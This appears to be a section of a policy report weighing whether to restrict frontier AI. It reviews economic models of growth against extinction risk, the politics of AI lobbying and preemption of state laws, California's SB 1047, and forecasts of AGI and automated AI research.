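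Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. It might come too early, move work into military laboratories, or turn into a permanent ban.

### Jones's model of growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2024) works out how much risk a society should accept in exchange for faster growth, and when it should continue with AI or stop. The figures below come from the 2023 working-paper version.

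In the simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% each year it runs, compared with the 2% a year Americans have been used to. Each year also carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society chooses how many years to run the AI, and if people survive, consumption stays at the level it has reached.

By official American estimates, a year of life is worth around $250,000, about six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth the risk. But as people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop running AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the 1% risk then offsets the 10% growth. In general, they should stop when *v* = *g*/*δ*, where *v* is the value of a year of life as a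 multiple of yearly consumption, *g* is the growth rate and *δ* is the yearly chance of extinction.

How soon they reach that point depends on *γ*, which measures how fast extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty.

| Value of extra money | Years AI runs | Consumption multiplied by | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls slowly (logarithmic utility, *γ* = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
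| Falls faster (*γ* = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| Falls faster still (*γ* = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the answer in every row is to stop immediately, because the risk is then as bad as losing 12% of consumption, which outweighs the 10% gain. Jones says he made up both percentages, so a government can't use the model to determine which row it is in, or whether it should start at all.

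### Why one assumption changes so much

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. With *γ* = 2, well-being has a ceiling. On Jones's scale, being dead scores 0 and living as an average American does today scores 6. Someone 55 times richer scores 10 with logarithmic utility, but with *γ* = 2 no amount of wealth raises the score above 7.

The gamble in the first row is a one-in-three chance of extinction in exchange for a 55-fold rise in consumption. With logarithmic utility, its average score is 6.7, a little better than the 6 people have already. With *γ* = 2, the average falls to about 4.7, and nobody should take the gamble. So people who agree completely about the danger may still disagree about whether to take the gamble, depending on how much they think extra consumption would improve life for someone who is already comfortable.

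Jones leans towards caution here. If AI could produce infinite wealth overnight, logarithmic utility would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion he finds unappealing. He notes that a large economic literature uses values of *γ* above 1.

### What changes if AI also saves lives

In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly danger with a single chance of extinction when society adopts AI. He then calculates the highest risk worth taking, with and without medical advances that cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

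| Value of *γ* | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When *γ* is 2 or 3, assuming that AI brings infinite wealth rather than fast growth barely changes the acceptable risk, but assuming that it halves the death rate raises the acceptable risk to more than a quarter. At least in this model, extra years of life do not lose their value as extra money does, so the prospect of living longer can offset a larger risk of losing years of life to AI.

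Simple arithmetic accounts for most of the effect. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year and adds a 1% death rate, for a total of 2%. Halving the death rate lowers the total to 1.5%, which makes the future worth a third more. A gamble with that payoff breaks even at a 25% risk of losing the future, and growth accounts for the remaining few percentage points.

Growth alone is therefore a weak reason to take a large risk, unless people value money in the way Jones finds unappealing. The medical argument is much stronger, but it holds only if AI dramatically extends life.

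### Accepting the gamble and paying to improve it

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) takes AI development as given and asks how much people should pay to make it safer. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head.

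Some of the risk cannot be removed, and money might not reduce the rest efficiently. In Jones's main case, the chance of extinction is 1%, safety spending could at best halve it, and spending a whole year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. He finds that the country should still spend 15.8% of GDP, or about $13,000 per person, every year for ten years. This would lower the chance of extinction to 0.67%. If the initial risk were 0.5%, he finds the country should spend 8.3%.

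Since nobody knows the true numbers, he also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations, either because the risk was tiny or because spending hardly reduced it. These estimates leave out future generations. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes.

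The argument's weak point is that Jones has no data on how far safety spending reduces the risk of extinction. But anyone who uses his first paper to defend the gamble should take the second seriously too. He adds that AI laboratories create large negative externalities, so the outcome without government intervention is almost certainly inefficient, and he asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that selfish actors will accept riskier gambles than humanity should. Even a society that wants to take the gamble therefore has a reason not to let developers decide how much risk to accept.

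### Who agreed to the operation

Unlike a heart patient who consents to surgery, humanity has not consented to the risk of developing superintelligence. A commenter on LessWrong objected that Bostrom's analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lets a utilitarian planner decide when to operate and ignores the patient's own preferences. People may want the world not to end, or want their children to have happy lives, and counting only their own remaining years leaves out those preferences.

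A defender can reply that nobody consented to the present death rate either. A ban would also be imposed on people who object to it, including those with an illness that AI might cure. Governments routinely make such decisions without every citizen's consent, usually through an elected legislature.

This reply is fair as far as it goes, but it supports letting legislatures decide, while at present a few companies mostly do. A legislature also answers only to its own voters, and the danger extends to everyone else. Agreement would be hard to find in any case, because people's interests differ. Jones and Bostrom both conclude that the poor have more reason to gamble than the comfortable, and Bostrom adds the old and the sick. (Häggström is 58, and he would rather not.)

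As Jones points out, both models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10% of the population. The same reasoning would justify killing 97% of people at random if the survivors would live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Almost everyone would call this mass murder. Jones concedes that people's instinct to treat extinction differently could justify accepting less risk.

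### People who do not exist yet

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people. In a preface, Bostrom says that he had planned a second analysis focused on reducing the risk of extinction, which may never get done, and that readers should not fixate on his numbers. Counting future generations makes delay much easier to justify. If humanity could otherwise last for a million years, a ten-year delay uses up a thousandth of 1% of that time, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by even that much. As Bostrom notes, he argued in 2003 that counting future generations could justify very long delays.

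Defenders reply that democratic governments do not give future people anything like this weight. Shulman and Thornley think they could not, since doing so would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. Jones also finds, in a second model that includes people not yet born at a discount, that giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite wealth and *γ* is 2, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7% to 3% when AI leaves the death rate unchanged. When AI halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all the later generations live longer too.

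That 91% comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever, so it isn't a decisive answer to the objection. Future generations could have the same long lives if the present one waited 20 years and then built AI more safely. Jones says it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling, and only then to apply calculations like his. Counting future people therefore greatly strengthens the case for a delay that reduces the risk, but not the case for a permanent ban.

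### Benefits without the dangerous part

Much of what people hope for might come from existing AI, or from specialised systems that predict protein shapes or read scans. A cap on the largest training runs would not restrict these systems. It would forgo only the extra benefit of more powerful general systems, which the calculations above may overstate. Houlden extends the model in Jones's *The AI Dilemma* and finds that growth available without advanced AI weakens the case for accepting a high risk.

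Bostrom replies that narrower AI is unlikely to reduce mortality greatly in a short time, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach billions of people. But trials would presumably also delay a superintelligent system's treatments, unless regulators agreed to skip them. He also concedes that a medical breakthrough from narrower AI would change his answer. If ageing were about to slow by 90%, a 50-year wait for safer AI would harm existing people less than a ten-year wait would now.

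A better reply is that nobody can confidently separate beneficial AI research from dangerous AI research. The same general models write software, help chemists and answer patients' questions, so a rule that stops the next model also stops benefits that no one has thought of yet. How much this matters depends on whether cures for ageing need superintelligence or only more biological research, and neither side has shown which.

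### Early benefits and unseen protection

A government that finds the risk unacceptable would still have to keep a restriction in place, which would be difficult even without lobbying by companies that profit from AI. In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, thinks this would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons, because most countries gave up little of everyday use when they gave up the bomb. Restricting AI would mean giving up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields. The opponents would include oncologists and farmers, and he doubts that any administration could resist them indefinitely.

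He probably overstates how quickly they would object. A limit on training new models would not take away the tools oncologists already use, and people are harder to organise around a drug nobody has invented than around one a government withdraws. His argument is stronger against a restriction lasting many years, because people would notice that the tools had stopped improving.

Protection from catastrophe, by contrast, is nearly invisible. Suppose a restriction halves the yearly chance of catastrophe from 1% to 0.5%. Over a four-year term, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 98% with the restriction and 96% without it. Voters would almost certainly see no catastrophe under either policy, but a government that imposed the restriction would have given up growth and new medicines. Bostrom lists a similar problem among the ways a pause can fail. If it comes too early, people may decide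 it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

Governments do sustain some burdensome precautions. Strict drug approval and Covid restrictions are two examples, and in both cases the public had seen the harm before it accepted the burden. Congress tightened the drug approval law in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly abroad, and American patients have waited for approval under strict rules ever since. Covid restrictions were far more burdensome, but they were fairly short, and people could count the dead every day.

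## The view that politics blocks restriction

Political obstacles could prevent limits on frontier AI research even if most voters wanted them. Proponents of this view usually point to AI companies' political spending. They also argue that voters and officials neglect disasters that have never happened, and that many people can block a bill. Those two obstacles would exist even if the companies spent nothing.

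### Few losers, many winners

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI developers $2 billion each and would be worth $100 to each of 200 million adults. The rule's total benefit would be twice its cost. A developer that spends $20 million on lobbying gains if this raises the chance of defeating the rule by more than one percentage point. A citizen who gives $10 to support the rule gains only if the gift raises its chance of passing by more than ten percentage points, and a gift that small can't do that. Citizens also get the protection whether or not they helped to pay for it, so most leave the lobbying to others.

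George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that established firms often want regulation because a government can keep out competitors that the firms cannot keep out themselves. Economists call the result regulatory capture. Olson's account suggests that AI developers will fight costly rules, while Stigler's suggests that they will ask for rules that cost their rivals more.

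Companies can capture regulators without pressuring them, because officials who learn about a technology mainly from the people who sell it may come to see its dangers as the sellers do. Chatham House, a British policy institute, points out that agencies lack the computers and staff to evaluate frontier models on their own, so they rely on what developers report or the access developers grant. In 2023 Britain promised its new AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than major laboratories spend in a week.

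### Dangers that have never happened

Fishermen who take too many fish can see the catch shrink each year, and many communities have learned from this to agree on limits. Jonathan Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, argues that rare catastrophes give societies no such chance to learn. He gives several reasons why societies neglect these risks. People judge a risk partly by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall an extinction. Their concern does not grow in proportion to the number of possible victims. The threat of lawsuits or punishment also deters little when the disaster might destroy the courts.

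Wiener, a legal scholar, expects experts to worry more than the public about such catastrophic risks, although the public usually worries more than experts about dangers that have made headlines. He also thinks the best reason to act early is that nobody can learn from experience of a catastrophe, rather than uncertainty about its probability. This answers some of the sceptics' case for waiting, but he warns that a precaution against one catastrophe may raise the risk of another.

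American opinion in 2026 only partly fits this account. The public was concerned about AI: two-thirds of voters in an exit poll said it would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But the same article reports that 43 cities voted to restrict data centres, which people can see being built and blame for their electricity bills. Voters acted first against the part of AI they had experienced, much as Wiener would predict.

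### How many people can stop a bill

A federal bill normally has to pass a committee and a floor vote in each chamber and then get the President's signature, so opponents can block it by winning at any one of these five stages. If a bill had a 70% chance at each stage, and the stages were independent, its overall chance would be about 17%. This understates the chance, because a bill popular enough to pass the House probably also has support in the Senate.

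Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for the election group Leading the Future, which opposes strict AI rules, reminded his opponents of this after the midterms. The new Democratic majority will have 56 senators, so it will need four Republicans to pass a bill and many more to override a veto.

Some of the obstruction comes from disputes over committee power that have nothing to do with AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to be the next Speaker, had left open the possibility of a special House panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that incoming committee leaders lobbied against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

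Veto points favour whoever prefers existing law. On frontier research, that means opponents of restriction, but veto points have also stopped bills the industry wanted.

### Lobbying in Washington

Three of the most prominent AI companies spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists the amounts in their filings as $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, which add up to $5.79 million. The $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group, the Project On Government Oversight. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting, since Nvidia reports under a definition in the tax code and the other two under the lobbying law.

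*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026) reports that the three companies spent 61% more on lobbying than in the same quarter of 2025. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million, the most of any large technology company.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* uses a broader count and reports that clients paid Washington lobbying firms almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. This overstates spending through those firms, because it includes the whole fee when a filing lists AI among several issues, but it also leaves out the lobbyists that companies employ themselves. The total combines spending by opposing sides. For example, the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to stop AI companies from weakening copyright, paid lobbyists more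 than $1 million.

These totals don't show what the companies asked for. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI lobbied on safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that disclosure forms list topics without showing whether the company supported a given clause, and that the amount spent doesn't show whether it got its way.

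The sums spent on politics are also oddly small if they determine whether a technology worth trillions is restricted. The economist Gordon Tullock raised a version of this puzzle in 1972, when he asked why companies spend so little on politics if politics can do so much for them. Lobbying may mainly help officials who already agree, which costs little. Or officials may give way because they expect much larger spending at the next election.

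### Election spending

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its founders copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent money to support allies in both parties and oppose critics. An article on Rep. Lieu's website links Fairshake's heavy spending in 2024 to the passage of a major stablecoin law. Public First, a rival network that supports candidates who favour stricter AI regulation, began months after Leading the Future.

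| | Leading the Future and affiliates | Public First and affiliates |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single federal framework that overrides stronger state rules | Stricter regulation |
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, $12.5 million each | Dario Amodei, $1 million; other Anthropic executives and staff |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count |
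| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit reported the spending and results. The data on donations to Leading the Future come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a database of federal filings. Citation Needed counts only $37.3 million of independent expenditures, such as advertisements for or against a named candidate. NDTV Profit's higher figure may include other kinds of spending.

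The network's income is even harder to establish. It announced in April that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But its main committee had reported only $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). An affiliated nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, which may explain part of the difference. NDTV Profit describes the $140 million as "committed", and Brockman later backed out of giving another $25 million after OpenAI employees objected.

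Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit tied to Public First, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company stipulated that its gifts could not be spent on elections.

The election figures show money on both sides of AI regulation, although Brendan Steinhauser, who heads a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The figures still support Olson's argument, because much of the money for regulation also came from people at an AI company, and very little seems to have come from the scattered public who would benefit.

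Leading the Future's record of 41 wins is weak evidence of its power, since many of its candidates held safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found the same pattern at Fairshake, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The most expensive AI contest was the Democratic congressional primary in New York's 12th district, where Alex Bores, the architect of the state's RAISE Act, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. He lost despite the larger spending on his side, so money did not decide the race. But another legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill may notice only that Bores faced $8 million of hostile advertising after sponsoring one.

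By late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general elections, and observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Alex Jacquez, a critic of the industry and former adviser to President Biden, said after the election that on this issue members of Congress would fear voters more than the industry's spending.

### California's SB 1047

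SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, came closer than any other major American bill to setting conditions on frontier training itself. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and later versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to adapt.

| Stage | What the final bill would have required |
|---|---|
| Before training starts | Protect the model against theft and misuse. Build the means to shut it down fully. Write a safety protocol that says how the developer will test the model and when it would shut it down, publish a redacted copy, and put senior staff in charge of compliance. |
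| During training | Keep those protections working, follow the protocol, and report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. |
| Before any use other than training or testing, or any release | Assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Do not use or release it if an unreasonable risk remains. |
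| Every year from 2026 | Hire an independent auditor. |

The definition of a full shutdown included halting training. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who could train such a model, and be able to cut them off.

The bill was much weaker than a licensing requirement, because no official would have approved a training run in advance and the developer would have written its own protocol. But it would have barred companies from starting a run without the protections, and its ban on risky use would have applied inside the company, before any customer saw the model. No American law in force today imposes either restriction.

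Google, Meta, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed California's SB 1047, as did several trade groups. OpenAI argued that the federal government should handle frontier AI safety and that the bill might drive engineers and companies out of the state. Developers of open models feared being held liable for what others did with weights they had published. The prominent computer scientists Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li and the former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill.

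Hinton, Bengio and Russell supported the bill, as did Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Anthropic first asked for changes. In August the legislature dropped a proposed new agency, replaced criminal penalties for false statements with civil ones, and limited the main fines to cases in which someone had suffered harm or faced an imminent threat. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

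The Assembly passed the final version of the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He called for more empirical evidence and objected to the bill's focus on large models. He also complained that its rules did not depend on whether a system operated in a risky setting or made critical decisions, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic functions. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

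The governor's reasons do not match the industry's very well. If he worried that small models may be as dangerous as large ones, he should have wanted a broader law, which OpenAI and Meta certainly did not. He may have meant the objection, or it may have been a cover for giving in to them. He had also said publicly that month that he feared a chilling effect on the industry, an argument the opponents had made.

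Companies that opposed the bill failed to stop it in either chamber, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 54 votes in the Assembly, and California's legislature has not done so for more than forty years. Newsom then asked a group of experts that included Li for advice on a new approach, and the following year he signed the milder SB 53.

### The attempt to override state laws

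State bills like these led the industry to seek preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. Companies mainly argue that fifty sets of rules would be expensive to follow. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that 1,134 state AI bills were introduced in 2025 and 131 became law. CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. The group assumes that AI would be adopted faster, and most of the $600 billion is the extra tax revenue that would result.

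In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Republicans chose a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general objected, a five-year compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes how Republican leaders looked for another bill to attach it to that autumn. The annual defence bill passed without it.

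The administration then tried to curb state AI laws itself. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. It also denied certain federal broadband funds to states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's where the two conflicted.

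Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, argues that neither the President nor the commission can cancel a state law. They may not need to if states weaken their own laws, as Colorado did. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, the state replaced the act in May 2026, before any court had ruled, with a milder law that EPIC said removed many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably contributed to the change, but Governor Jared Polis had already turned against strict state rules. A year earlier he had supported a federal moratorium, according to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025).

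Congress has meanwhile moved towards a narrower form of preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covered a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They introduced their FRONTIER Act on 23 July. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Keith reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who has proposed his own AI safety bill, objected to a three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

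On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would reverse the clause, so that federal law would set minimum rules and states could keep or pass stricter ones. Obernolte had not agreed to the change by 1 December, according to Lau and colleagues, and Trahan may go ahead without him. So after 18 months of effort the industry had no federal law overriding the states, and the leading House bill was becoming one that the industry might not want.

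This history counts against the simple version of the political explanation, in which companies' political spending gets them the policies they want. It fits the veto-point version better, because Congress found it just as hard to shield AI developers from state regulation as to restrict them itself.

### Developers who ask for rules

If companies block regulation, it is odd that some of them request it, as OpenAI and Amodei did in 2026.

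AI companies that call for regulation may mean it, since a law that slowed everyone would let them slow down without falling behind. Anthropic's support for the amended SB 1047, which its largest competitors fought, is some evidence of this, as is its $20 million gift to a group that campaigns for stricter rules.

A more suspicious reading draws on Stigler's theory that established companies use regulation to keep out competitors. An essay from the R Street Institute argues that legislators who lack expertise turn to the companies they want to regulate, and end up with "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats". If compliance cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in sales and 10% from one with $200 million. But SB 1047 exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train, and SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its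 main duties, so neither put much burden on newcomers until they had grown large. Google and OpenAI also opposed SB 1047, which they would have had reason to support if it protected them from competitors. The theory better fits rules that hold developers responsible for every later use of a model, because those rules most burden competitors that publish their model weights.

Companies may also ask for regulation because they expect some law to pass and want a weak one. Leading the Future opposes only strict regulation and separate state rules, so a mild federal law that overrode the states would suit it well. In 2024, OpenAI argued that California should leave the subject to the federal government, which had much the same effect while the federal government was doing nothing. Even Anthropic's requests on SB 1047 weakened the bill, though Anthropic argued that they made it more workable.

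These motives can coexist in one company, and OpenAI is not united. Its president used his own money to help fund the campaign against Bores while the company was asking for mandatory tests. A developer's reaction to a strict bill that is about to pass is better evidence of its motives than a general call for regulation, because the bill would place definite burdens on the developer. Anthropic did moderately well by this standard in 2024, and OpenAI did badly.

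### Influence or agreement

A legislator who votes the way AI companies want may have given in to them or agree with them. Voting records don't show which, and campaign spending is little better as evidence, because groups like Leading the Future tend to support candidates who already share their views or are sure to win.

Changes over time would be better evidence. Researchers could compare what sponsors of AI safety bills did before and after the Bores primary in June 2026. If sponsors in vulnerable seats dropped their bills afterwards while those in safe seats carried on, fear of the industry's money would be the likely reason. Nobody appears to have done this study. At least one case counts against this explanation. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors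 oppose.

Internal documents would also help, such as emails in which an official objects to a change and then accepts it after a donor calls. An amendment that copies a company's wording is weaker evidence, since the official may have asked the company for technical help.

Comparing countries rarely settles whether politics blocks restriction. In 2022 France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but by late 2023 it was resisting those rules together with Germany and Italy. In between, the French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, a former French digital minister, warned that the Act "could kill Mistral". Kraus suggests that this helps explain France's reversal, but a government with a promising national company to protect might have changed its mind without hearing from him.

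An industry argument against regulation is most revealing when following it would also hurt part of the industry. Anyone who opposes a moratorium because China would catch up should also want to keep advanced chips out of China, but Nvidia, the world's leading AI chipmaker, wants to sell them there. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The decision looks more like a result of influence than of conviction about the race, although officials have argued that such sales keep China dependent on American technology. Speaker Johnson, by contrast, has supported adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues. That position is consistent with his own argument about China and goes against Nvidia's wishes.

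## How near the danger is

In the spring of 2026, a panel of AI experts put the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI) at around 2050. In November, another group of forecasters said that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027. A legislator could cite the experts as a reason to wait and the other group as a reason for emergency measures. But the two groups were forecasting different events, and people often confuse three:

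- General AI does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.
- Automated AI research requires less, because the system only has to be good at building AI. Its developer can use it privately and never sell it.
- AI able to cause a catastrophe may not need to be general or to do research. A model that helps the wrong person design a virus could be enough.

### The main forecasts

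The most systematic forecasts come from a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their latest answers. The AI Futures Project, the small group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, updates its own forecasts every few months, and *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, quotes its November figures. One researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, built a deliberately conservative model for *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Anthropic gave the White House an official forecast in March 2025, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, believes no other AI company has one. The research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers, but that was in 2023.

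| Forecaster and date | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if it happens before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
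| AI Impacts, 2023 | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | AI matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 |
| METR model, February 2026 | AI does more than 99% of AI research and development | Late 2032 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026, quoted by thezvi | AI can take over AI research | Likely in 2027 |
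| AI Futures Project, November 2026, quoted by thezvi | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

The expert panel's midpoint of 2050 for AGI applies only if AGI arrives before 2100. The institute asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. Multiplying that by the 50% chance of arrival by 2050 gives roughly a 40% chance overall. The experts also gave a 25% chance that AGI would come by 2039 if it came before 2100, which works out at about a 20% chance within 13 years. Multiplying medians like this is only approximate, but the result makes AGI a much nearer prospect than the 2050 date alone suggests.

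The AI Impacts survey shows how much wording can affect forecasts. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that did every task better and more cheaply could also do every occupation. The forecast dates for all tasks and all occupations should therefore be about the same, yet they are 69 years apart. The forecasting site Metaculus has a similar pair of questions. The first is about when a system will pass a set of tests that includes a school mathematics exam and an old video game. The second is stricter because the system must also assemble a complicated model car. Forecasters there have generally expected the stricter standard to be met several years later.

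Most forecasts of AGI's arrival have moved earlier, though the AI Futures Project has revised its dates in both directions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, finds that all five groups of forecasters it reviewed had shortened their estimates in recent years, but that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable. In the 2022 tournament on existential risks, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed. The 2026 panel's superforecasters gave roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2047, though under a different definition.

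### Where definitions stop explaining the gap

The expert panel's forecast of 2050 and the AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 don't contradict each other. The panel's definition of AGI requires a product on sale that outperforms most professionals in every desk job. In 2027, a company could have an AI that runs its research but doesn't meet that definition.

The project gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. That event is much closer to AGI, which the panel's experts were forecasting, and here the two do disagree, since the experts gave AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039.

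Much of this disagreement is about what happens after AI takes over AI research. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating, and the remaining abilities might follow within months. Genewein and colleagues treat this as possible, but point out that growth in finite systems normally meets obstacles and levels off. They think nobody knows at what point that would happen to AI research.

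The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. The AI Futures Project assumes that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or voluntary slowdown. The panel was asked what would actually happen, allowing for any laws passed in the meantime. The panel also answered about six months before METR's investigation of Anthropic was published, and that investigation was the biggest single influence on the project's November forecasts.

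### Extrapolating to automated research

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project explained a simple way to forecast the arrival of what it calls an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method is to take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one to leave only the improvement, and assume that the improvement doubles at regular intervals.

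Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimated that AI already made coding twice as fast, that the improvement (the speed-up minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. On these estimates, the improvement would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows results under other assumptions.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time of the improvement | Automated Coder arrives |
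|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.5 months | Late 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | Spring 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2x | 10 months | Early 2030 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

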